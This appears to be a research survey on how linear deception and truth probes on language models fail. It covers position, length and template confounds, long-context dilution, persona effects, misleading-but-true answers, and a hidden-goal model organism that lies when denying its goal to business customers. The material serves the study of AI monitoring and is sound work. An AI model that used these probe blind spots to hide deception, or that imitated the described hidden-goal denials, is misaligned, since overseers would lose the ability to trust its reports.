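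A researcher can separate these explanations by editing the text. If replacing the first sentence with a true one lowers the score at "nine", the score carried over from that sentence. If changing only the system prompt lowers it, the score came from the prompt. To test whether the score reflects a coming lie, the researcher can cut the reply after "nine", have the model continue it many times, and check whether lies follow high-scoring stopping points more often than low-scoring ones.

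### Unusual activations at the first tokens

The first token of an input often has an activation very different from those of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the cause in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps add values to a few entries of the activation that are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. These values stay in the residual stream until late layers add nearly equal values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the spike appears in the seventh of 36 layers and lasts until the final two, so it is present in the activations that a middle-layer probe reads.

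Sun and colleagues found that more than 98% of vocabulary items produce an activation spike when they come first, and that full stops and line breaks can produce a similar one. The activation entries that spike stay in nearly fixed proportion to one another, so the probe's score at such a token is nearly constant and carries little information about the text.

A constant spike can still distort a response score. A spike that adds 50 to one token's score raises the mean of a 10-token reply by 5 and the mean of a 100-token reply by 0.5. If the lies in a dataset are shorter than the honest replies, the probe will seem to detect them. Spikes can also damage training. If one activation in 100 is 1,000 in some entry while the others vary by about 1, the standard deviation of that entry is about 100. Rescaling to unit variance then shrinks the ordinary variation to a hundredth of its size.

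The first token in a chat is usually a marker before the system prompt, so applying the probe only to the reply avoids that spike. The risk is greater for probes trained on bare statements and for replies with many line breaks.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) offers a quick test for position effects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate components, on sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". Some components fired on "I" and looked like pronoun detectors. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, those components fired on the number instead. The same edit can be used to test a deception probe. If the peak score moves to the new first token, it was due to position.

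*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranked tokens in deception transcripts from Liars' Bench, partly by how much of each activation is concentrated in its largest entries. It ranked the input highest in both models tested. That measure also responds to the structure of a position, so the paper does not claim that its ranking is specific to deception.

### Full stops and sentence ends

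A full stop has little meaning of its own, but it is the first token at which the model has read the whole sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on the last-layer activation at the full stop and recovered the sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A deception probe may therefore peak at a full stop because the sentence was a lie, rather than because the probe responds to punctuation.

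Models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In GPT-2, an early small model, punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers. This was true of one layer of 24 in a DeepSeek model and of no layers in Gemma.

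They also replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different text, then asked the model about a fact from that text. DeepSeek's answers matched the other text about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. The swap barely changed Gemma's answers, so a result about full stops in one model family is poor evidence about another. None of these experiments used a deception probe.

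An advantage of reading every sentence at its full stop is that the token is always the same. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured the effect of letting the token vary. At layer 0, before the model has computed anything, an activation encodes only the identity of its token, so a truth probe that reads a shared full stop there must score exactly 0.5. When the sentences ended in the word that made them true or false, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534. This small leak made truth look like a single direction in every model, when the direction actually reflected the final word.

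*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a more reassuring result. Truth probes trained on prompts ending in a colon had very similar directions to probes trained on the same prompts ending in a full stop, especially in later layers. But this comparison covers only the direction of the weights, and a per-token display also depends on the level of the scores. For example, the same direction can separate true from false at two kinds of token even if every score, honest or not, is three points higher at one of them.

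A difference in average score between words and full stops also affects the mean score of a whole reply. Suppose that in honest replies words average 0.5 and full stops average 4. An honest reply with one full stop in every five tokens then has a mean score of 1.2, while one with a full stop in every 20 tokens has a mean of about 0.68. The reply with shorter sentences looks more deceptive, even though both are honest.

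### Chat-template tokens

Before a chat model reads a conversation, a chat template adds markers showing where each message starts and ends and who is speaking. These markers appear in the same places in every conversation, and their activations may have little in common with those of ordinary words. Including them in a response's average score adds an offset that is largest for short replies.

There is little direct evidence about how chat-format markers affect deception probes. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* always read the last token before the end-of-turn marker. When the researchers fill in "Yes." as the answer to a follow-up question, that token is probably the full stop. The display in *Probing and Steering* colours only the tokens inside a chosen mask, which can also exclude markers.

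Templates can also change which text the model receives. By default, the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 templates delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns, while the Kimi K3 template keeps it. *Telling FIBS* found that keeping the reasoning raised every AUROC on Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 in the experiment where a hint pushed models to switch their answers. Two groups can therefore get different scores from the same saved transcript and the same probe. Researchers should publish the exact rendered text, including markers, with the scores.

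### Drift over a long conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation grows. In Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the target is factuality rather than deception. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, always reading the "Yes" or "No" token. They then asked further questions after conversations of different lengths, and measured how far the factual answer outscored the non-factual one:

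margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe now ranks the answers the wrong way round.

In the simplest conversation, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative within a few turns. To rule out the possibility that the probe only tracked the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and tried other conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin still turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, but it stayed positive for general science questions asked at the same point.

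Length alone doesn't explain this contrast, because it would have weakened the signal on the general questions too. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. A correction based only on token position would miss both effects. The effects were much weaker for clearly fictional stories, and for the same conversations in the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters. A reversed margin could reflect a changed belief or only a changed role.

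### When the text becomes very long

The starkest failure on long text comes from a probe that detects something other than deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in huge amounts of code, at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set each threshold beforehand on validation data without long prompts.

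| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

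An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token before averaging, did nearly as badly as the plain mean. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest-scoring window worked almost as well without that training.

The first two rows show that the linear probe went wrong in how it combined token scores, since both rows use the same kind of training and score individual tokens in the same way. The moving average caught almost all the long attacks, so the scores near the harmful request must usually have stayed high. Averaging over the whole prompt diluted them, because a 1,000-token request makes up about a thousandth of such a prompt. Using the highest moving average also caused more false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless passage that scores high.

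No one has tested whether a deception probe would fail in the same way at this scale, but averaging does dilute the score of a short lie in a long response. A five-token lie with a mean score of 3, followed by 95 honest tokens at 0, gives a response score of 0.15. The probes in *Telling FIBS* raised false alarms on BashArena, a set of long agent tasks, unless the follow-up question named the hidden side task specifically, which may be a sign of the opposite problem. Length can therefore cause misses or false alarms at a fixed threshold, depending on how the probe combines its scores.

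Dilution and drift are easy to tell apart because later text cannot affect earlier activations. Adding honest sentences after a lie leaves the lie's scores unchanged, so any fall in the response score is dilution. Adding the same sentences before the lie can change its scores, and that change is drift. Kramár and colleagues used both placements, but their miss rates combine the two.

### Balancing length between lies and honest replies

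Even short texts can give the label away if lies tend to be longer or shorter. *Confidently Deceptive*, as noted earlier, found that the largest component of response-averaged activations tracked length. The makers of the FIBS dataset dealt with length in several steps:

1. A model shortened long honest answers that followed an honest first reply.
2. The researchers limited short stock answers to 30% of each group of deceptive follow-ups. Judges had rejected many of the longer, generated lies but none of the stock ones, so short answers would otherwise have dominated.
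3. Within each family of transcripts, they sorted the final replies into ten groups by length and also grouped the transcripts by number of messages.
4. In each group they removed examples of the more common label, until the share of lies was within 0.06 of the share in the whole set.
5. They checked the balance again after drawing the final sample, which cut it from 165,851 transcripts to 163,016.

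Under the 0.06 limit, a probe can gain very little from a reply's length group. In the worst case for a family with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, half the length groups are 56% lies and the other half 44%. A detector that used only the length group would then have an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.56. Lengths can still differ within a group, especially in the top tenth, which has no upper limit. Editing also leaves traces in the text. The researchers shortened or restyled 12,140 replies, and if the shortened ones are mostly honest, a probe might learn to recognise condensed prose.

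The FIBS transcripts are balanced in length between labels, so a probe trained on them has no length cue to learn. However, few of them are as long as the texts on which the Gemini probes failed. Half have fewer than about 570 tokens and 99% have fewer than about 10,150, although the longest has 190,011.

### A probe trained at one position and read at another

Cooney and colleagues trained their instructed-pairs probe only on the last five tokens of unfinished statements, but in use it also scores opening words and full stops.

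Training fits the constant b so that zero separates honest from deceptive activations at the trained positions. At any other kind of token, say a full stop, the average honest score is

w·m + b

where m is the average honest activation at full stops. Nothing in the training data constrains this value, because the probe never saw a full stop. It could be −3 or 4. A reader who compares colours across a reply is therefore comparing scores with different zero points.

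A probe can perform well on whole replies even if its token scores follow position, length or format. Natarajan and colleagues found that the range of tokens used for training hardly mattered, but they measured performance on whole responses. If full stops raise the scores of deceptive and honest replies equally, the ranking of replies stays the same, but the scores displayed for individual tokens are still wrong.

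Training and reading a probe at the same position avoids the problem but gives up the per-token display. Follow-up probes, for instance, train on the "Yes" or "No" after an added question and read that same token, so they give no scores for the words of the original reply. The contrast score goes further by subtracting one score from another at the same position in the same conversation, which cancels any offset that the position adds to both.

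### Correcting the scores

For a probe that must score every token, the remedy is to compare each token with honest tokens of the same kind.

1. Collect honest replies from the probed model, under prompts similar to those in the test set. Keep them separate from the test data.
2. Sort their tokens into cells by position in the reply (first token, tokens 2 to 10, 11 to 100, later), speaker (system, user, assistant) and class (word, sentence-ending punctuation, other punctuation, line break, template marker).
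3. For each cell c, compute the mean score μ_c and the standard deviation σ_c.
4. Replace each score in the test set by the position-corrected score

z_t = (s_t − μ_c) / σ_c

5. Recompute the AUROC between responses and within responses, and see whether the lie signal remains.

The corrected score is the number of standard deviations by which a token scores above honest tokens in its cell. Because the baseline contains only honest text, the correction doesn't remove increases caused by lying. For example, a full stop that scores high only after lies will still score high after the correction.

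Tokens from one reply resemble each other, so the number of different replies in a cell matters more than the number of tokens. It is better to merge rare cells than to trust a mean from three replies. Live monitoring can use cells based on position from the start of a reply, but not cells such as "last tenth of the reply", because the reply's length is unknown until the model finishes.

Here is the safe example again, with the scores from the start of the report and an invented full stop:

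| Token | Raw score | Honest mean in cell | Honest spread in cell | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| safe | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| already | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| empty | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| . | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The raw scores peak at the full stop, but full stops in honest statements average 4.0, so this one is only half a standard deviation above normal. The corrected scores peak at "empty" instead. If the raw score at the full stop had been 7.0, its corrected score would have been 3.0, and the full stop would have carried information about the lie.

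If an instruction to lie raises every score in a reply, the correction will not remove that increase unless the honest baseline includes replies written under the same instruction. The correction also does not help with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, which depended on the topic as well as the position.

### Moving the same lie

The final test is to put one lie at the start, in the middle and at the end of an otherwise honest reply. To hold the wording constant, write two versions of the context, one in which a log shows that the safe was full and one in which it shows that the safe was empty. "The safe was already empty" is then a lie in the first version and true in the second. At each place p, compute

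D_p = mean corrected score of the sentence when false − mean corrected score when true

and average it over many such pairs. These invented results show two patterns to look for:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Probe B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

Probe A separates the false sentence from the true one about equally well at every position in the reply. Probe B separates them only late in the reply, a weakness that would not have shown up if every lie in the evaluation came at the end. Plotting the raw scores is also useful, because if the highest peak stays in the last sentence when the lie moves, the probe is responding to the end of the reply.

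Rearranged replies are off-policy, since the model didn't write them in that order. As a partial check, one can prompt the model to write its own replies with the claim in each position and see whether D_p follows the same pattern.

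## Testing whether the score follows the model's beliefs

A probe can pass every test for wording, position and length and still detect false statements rather than lies. Most test sets can't distinguish the two, because every lie in them is false and every honest reply is true. Distinguishing them requires cases where the model believes something false.

### Crossing truth, belief and statement

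Suppose a model reports whether a safe was full. The safe may have been full or empty, the model may believe either, and it may say either, which gives eight cases:

| The safe was | The model believes | The model says | Case | A lie? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | "Full" | Honest truth | No | No |
| Full | Full | "Empty" | Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Empty | "Empty" | Honest mistake | No | Yes |
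| Full | Empty | "Full" | Accidental truth | Yes | No |
| Empty | Empty | "Empty" | Honest truth | No | No |
| Empty | Empty | "Full" | Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | Full | "Full" | Honest mistake | No | Yes |
| Empty | Full | "Empty" | Accidental truth | Yes | No |

A lie detector and a truth detector give the same results for honest truths and ordinary lies. They differ on honest mistakes, which only the truth detector flags, and on accidental truths, which only the lie detector flags. The lower half of the table repeats the upper half with the words swapped, so a probe that reacts only to the word "empty" can't pass the test.

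A researcher can test whether a probe detects the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself by collecting each case twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. This works only if the model sometimes disobeys, because otherwise the instruction and the behavior always match.

A simple model of the score shows what each comparison measures:

s = a + λL + φF + ιI

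L is 1 if the statement contradicts the model's belief, F is 1 if it is false, and I is 1 if the model is under an instruction to deceive. Otherwise they are 0. Their effects on the score are λ, φ and ι, respectively. The usual test compares instructed lies with honest truths, whose scores differ by λ + φ + ι, so it can't measure each effect separately. If the instruction is the same, honest mistakes (false statements the model believes) differ from honest truths by φ, and accidental truths (true statements the model disbelieves) differ from honest truths by λ.

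The most informative single measure is the chance that an accidental truth scores above an honest mistake written under the same instruction. This AUROC is 1 for a perfect lie detector, 0 for a perfect truth detector and 0.5 for a detector of instructions. A probe with λ = 0.5, φ = 2 and ι = 1 scores honest mistakes 1.5 points above accidental truths, even though it scores instructed lies 3.5 points above honest truths.

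Checking that a model knows a fact before prompting it to lie removes the cases where its beliefs differ from the facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for instance, discards questions that the model ordinarily answers incorrectly. This is reasonable for testing lies about things the model knows, but the discarded questions are a ready source of honest mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question every time, pressuring it to deny that answer will produce an accidental truth. Fine-tuning can also provide test cases by implanting false beliefs that behave much like real knowledge, although these beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic facts about the world.

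No probe has direct access to the facts, so a "truth detector" must rely on something in the activations that usually accompanies truth, such as how often a claim appears in the training text. That signal usually matches the model's belief on well-known facts but may differ from it on a misconception. If a model makes an honest mistake because it firmly believes a falsehood, its activations may contain nothing that marks the claim as false, so a probe can easily give it a low score. If the model is guessing, its activations may represent its uncertainty, and a probe that flags the guess may be detecting that uncertainty. Recording how consistently the model gives each wrong answer would help evaluators report firm errors and guesses separately.

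### Negation and rival explanations of truth

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that truth probes fail even on simple cases. They tested classifiers like those of Azaria and Mitchell, along with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. Classifiers trained on plain statements did not work on simple negations. "Paris is not in France" uses the same names as "Paris is in France" but has the opposite truth value, so a probe that detects only whether Paris and France are associated will get the negation wrong.

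Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that activations vary with truth along two directions, and that negation reverses one of them. In simplified form, a statement moves the activation by

τ(g + πq)

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, π is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and q are the two directions. Suppose g and q are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5. Training a difference-in-means probe on plain statements alone gives a direction proportional to g + q. True and false plain statements then score 3.25 and −3.25, but true and false negated statements score −1.25 and 1.25, so the probe ranks the negations backwards. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels q and leaves g, which works for both.

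The failure on negation therefore shows that plain statements alone are not enough to find a general representation of truth, not that models lack one. Model size may matter too. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher who had compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reported better generalisation in the larger ones.

The conceptual objection, that a probe may track something other than truth, is harder to answer. In any labelled set, the true and false sentences also differ in other ways. For example, the true ones may be those that most people would accept or that a reader could easily check. A probe can fit the labels by tracking any property that matches them. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses no labels but has the same problem. It looks for a confident score that flips between a statement and its negation, and a score for what most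 people online would say also fits that description.

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better prompts could reveal what a model believes, because the model may base its answer on what the prompt includes or omits. Economists face a related problem with human subjects, who may take cues from how an experimenter phrases a choice.

Later work has addressed this objection by testing rival properties one at a time. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests several probes, including truth probes trained on both plain and negated statements. These passed its test for probability, as earlier results showed, but failed its test for obedience. In the obedience test, researchers give the model the question "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. They then fill in either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. An AUROC of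 1 means that the probe always rates the wrong answer as less truthful. On Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe scored 0.070 and a version adapted to the chat format scored 0.105, so both nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful when it followed the format.

The deception probes did little better, with the instructed-pairs probe scoring 0.170 and the role-play probe 0.393. Only one of the eight earlier probes, built from the model's answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored above 0.5, and it ranked every pair in the wrong order on another test. The probes probably failed because models learn in training both to be honest and to follow instructions, so lying and disobeying usually appear together in the activations.

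The paper's own probe, trained partly on instructed wrong answers, passed with a score of 1.000. This shows that training can stop a probe from tracking a known alternative to belief. The result removes the best example for Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, but the objection still applies because the probe could be tracking an unknown alternative.

### Misleading statements that are true

A probe that follows the model's beliefs will still miss deception that involves no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from an American court. A lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

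Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and an answer that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger asked three small open models to choose an answer that would deceive without lying. After two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times and gave the honest answer 46 times.

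Berger then trained truth probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One version saw bare statements and the other saw each statement as the reply to a question. These are the shares of answers that each probe classified as deceptive:

| Model | Training | Misleading truths | False answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
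| Llama | Bare statements | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 82% | 65% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 64% | 80% | 5% |

The probes trained on bare statements caught false answers significantly more often than misleading ones on all three models. With probes trained on dialogues, the difference remained significant only on Gemma. Berger concludes that a lie detector tends to miss deception without lies, and that training on dialogues reduces this problem.

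The table also raises doubts about what the probes detect. The probes trained on bare statements flagged misleading truths two to three times as often as honest answers, whereas a probe that detected only truth would treat the two alike. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have learned something about deceptiveness. A more mundane explanation is that many misleading answers don't answer the question, and a probe trained on matching questions and answers may respond to that mismatch. Testing the probes on honest but off-topic replies would distinguish these explanations. The experimenter supplied the answers that the probes scored, so the flags don't show that any model was trying to mislead.

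When a probe flags a statement that is true but misleading, the flag is a false alarm for a lie detector but correct for a deception detector, so evaluations should count these statements separately. To detect deception, Berger proposes a different kind of probe that reads what the model expects the listener to believe. It would detect a misleading truth because the model represents the listener's resulting belief as false, even though the statement itself is true.

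### When the model speaks as someone else

Role-play makes it unclear which belief a probe should follow. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings also moved towards "true".

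One interpretation is that the probes failed. The models still had the modern facts, and a good detector would have registered the conflict between those facts and the models' answers. The other is that the persona has its own beliefs, which the model adopts while it plays the part, so the scholar is sincere and there is no lie to detect. Both interpretations predict Ghosh's readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

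#### Separating truth from what the persona would believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) came closer to the crossed design. For each of 15 historical personas, it used two groups of statements that are false today, one that the persona would have accepted and one that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Both groups are false, so any difference in how far the persona moves their scores reflects something other than truth.

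With a persona prompt, scores fell less for falsehoods that the persona would have accepted than for other falsehoods, for all 15 personas. But they didn't move far towards the scores of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, because prompting and ordinary fine-tuning on a persona change what the model says much more than what it represents as true.

The apparent conflict with Ghosh may come from a difference in measurement. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token. Ghosh's tests include reading a probe where the model gives its answer. A model may represent a user's claim as false and then, a few tokens later, prepare to endorse it in character.

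To see whether a changed reading goes with a changed belief, Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and asked whether it was sure, and they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. These are the results for three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B. The shift is on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one:

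| Fine-tuning | Shift in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the persona's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Its score shift was measured on statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the two behavioural rates cover a wider set of statements, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The top and bottom rows still fit the view that the probe follows belief, since the score and the behaviour either both change little or both change a lot. The middle row fits less well, because character training made models defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did but shifted the score less than half as much.

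#### True and false answers under one persona prompt

A persona prompt can also reveal the label, as an instruction to lie can. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected 8,916 responses from three models, half written as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, regardless of what the persona believes. In the original data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version that puts both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt.

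Another test gives a persona a private false belief but doesn't ask the model to express it. In one example, Nora takes 7 × 6 to be 13, and the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Persona answers, separate prompts | Persona answers, same prompt | Private belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pairs probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 |
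| Role-play probe | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 |
| Zou and colleagues' honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 1.000 |
| Follow-up probe ("Did you lie?") | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 |
| Truth probe adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 |
| The paper's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pairs and follow-up probes appeared to work only when the prompt revealed which answer was deceptive. When the true and false answers followed the same prompt, these probes tended to score the true answer as more deceptive.

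At least part of the follow-up probe's failure on personas, where its AUROC was 0.328, is probably a response to disobedience, since a true answer breaks character. If the persona's beliefs determine what counts as a lie, a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying, and the labels should be reversed. Each AUROC then becomes one minus its old value, and 0.328 becomes a modest success of 0.672. However, the same probe scored 0.141 on the bracket test, where no persona believes that 7 + 6 is 11, which counts against this reading.

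The results for the follow-up probe on Gemma 4 31B are harder to explain. The probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for probability, private belief and obedience, but 0.171 on personas with a shared prompt. Its score may track beliefs that the model adopts in character, which a description of Nora's private opinion would not produce. It may equally track some property that nobody has tested yet.

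Some of the labels are also debatable. The paper's own probe did worst on fictional personas, including a wizard who is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal. A wizard who says yes is describing his world correctly, so a lower deception score there may be correct.

#### One model with two personas

The Bird Labs organism from *Telling FIBS* combines two personas. Its hidden goal is to promote a fictional cloud provider, which it does with business customers but not with free-tier users. The system prompts in the test differ only in the line that names the customer's tier. The researchers compared the model's denials of the hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it never had.

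| Tier | AUROC | Denials of its own goal flagged | Honest denials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.997 | 94% | 2% |
| Free | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

The 2% detection rate on free-tier denials means the probe missed nearly all of them if they are lies, but it is the right rate if the free-tier persona sincerely believes that it has no hidden goal. Training gives the second view some support, because a penalty kept the free-tier behaviour close to the original model's. However, the AUROC for separating free-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal from other free-tier denials was 0.75, and it should be about 0.5 if both kinds were equally sincere. The difference could come from a trace of the goal or just from the topic of cloud computing.

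The researchers also selected examples differently for the two tiers. For business customers, they kept only denials where the model's reasoning revealed the goal, but they applied no such filter to the free tier. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, so a linear probe might behave differently.

The test would be clearer with a question that has the same true answer for every persona, such as "Which cloud provider do you recommend to business customers?" The true answer to "Do you have a hidden goal?" may differ between personas. If the free-tier persona names the wrong provider under pressure but the right one in neutral conversation, it knows the fact and is lying, and a sound probe should score the wrong answer as deceptive.

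### Removing and adding a direction

The persona studies show that probe readings and answers move together, which leaves open whether one produces the other. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it or add to it:

Removal: h′ = h − (h·u)u

Addition: h′ = h + αu

α sets the strength and sign of the push. If removing the activation's component along u changes the answers much more than removing a random direction does, the model was using something along u. If the answers stay the same, u wasn't necessary to produce them, at least while the rest of the activation was intact.

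A direction can predict lying perfectly without controlling it. For example, a persona might set two entries of the activation to 1. Later layers might use only the second entry to choose the answer, while the probe reads only the first. The probe would then predict every answer, but setting the first entry to 0 would change none of them.

Ghosh found that removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe read at the answer itself correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar for full-sentence answers and for personas induced by light fine-tuning. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident of the effect in at least four model families but less confident of the mechanism.

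A small effect from removing a direction may also mean that the model holds the same information elsewhere. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, CCS can find many perpendicular directions that all separate true from false statements, so removing one leaves the others. The post adds that removing a single direction can leave nothing for a linear classifier to use, but CCS doesn't find that direction. The difference between the average activations of the two classes is such a direction. Removing it makes the averages equal, and no linear classifier can then achieve a lower logistic loss on that data than one that ignores the activations. Even then, later layers can use non-linear traces that remain.

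A direction may still work as a lie detector even if it has only a weak causal effect on the model's answers. When a model lies, its belief by definition doesn't determine what it says, so a direction that encodes belief might have little influence on the answer. But the readings along that direction should stay the same when only the answer changes. In Ghosh's experiments, the readings changed with the persona, so they are poor evidence that the model kept a stable belief while playing the role. The removal tests don't explain why the readings changed.

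#### Spontaneous and instructed deception

The best place to detect deception may also differ from the best place to influence it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two on Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt stated a fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but no such instruction, and a judge model sorted the replies into honest and deceptive.

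| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, replies | Instructed, replies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, replies | Instructed, replies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, replies | Spontaneous, replies | 0.981 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, replies | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 |

Examples in the instructed set are labeled by the instruction the model received, so the probe's perfect score there could come from detecting the instruction rather than deception. The spontaneous set contains no such instruction, so the probe's score of 0.981 there is better evidence that it responds to deception. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe could barely predict spontaneous deception.

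That token nevertheless gave the best directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Luikham took the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations at that token and added it at every token as the model wrote. On spontaneous prompts, the judge's average fabrication score rose from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100 with the direction from instructed deception, but only to 45.9 with the direction from spontaneous deception.

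Subtracting the directions made the model more honest. Among spontaneous replies that had contained fabrications, 97% became honest with the instructed direction subtracted and 86% with the spontaneous one. Subtracting random directions of the same size made 35% honest, so more than a third of the apparent effect can come from disturbing the model in any way. There were few scenarios, but the gap between these directions and random ones is large.

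Luikham says that instructed directions generally steer better than spontaneous ones. The advantage is clear for fabrication but not for omission, where the spontaneous direction was better at both inducing and suppressing deception on spontaneous prompts.

These results are a reason not to choose a probe's token or layer by how well its direction steers. They also make steering weak evidence about belief, because steering that makes a model fabricate may change how the model interprets its task without changing its beliefs. A better causal test would check whether steering also changes behaviour that depends on the belief when the prompt doesn't ask about it. For example, adding a direction for "the user is a woman" should change the grammatical gender in a French translation as well as the answer to a direct question about the user's gender.

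### What a self-referring sentence proves about truth probes

All of these problems are empirical, and better data might solve them. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) gives a logical argument that a perfect truth probe is impossible. It adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth.

Any probe that classifies every sentence as true or false will misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE", because the sentence is false if the probe outputs "true" and true if it outputs "false".

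The argument is sound for any probe that always gives one of two verdicts, in any language that can describe the probe. It applies equally to a non-linear classifier or a panel of human judges, so despite the title, it doesn't depend on directions. It guarantees only that some errors exist. A probe could be right about every sentence that doesn't mention its own output, and the argument doesn't establish how often it would misclassify the others.

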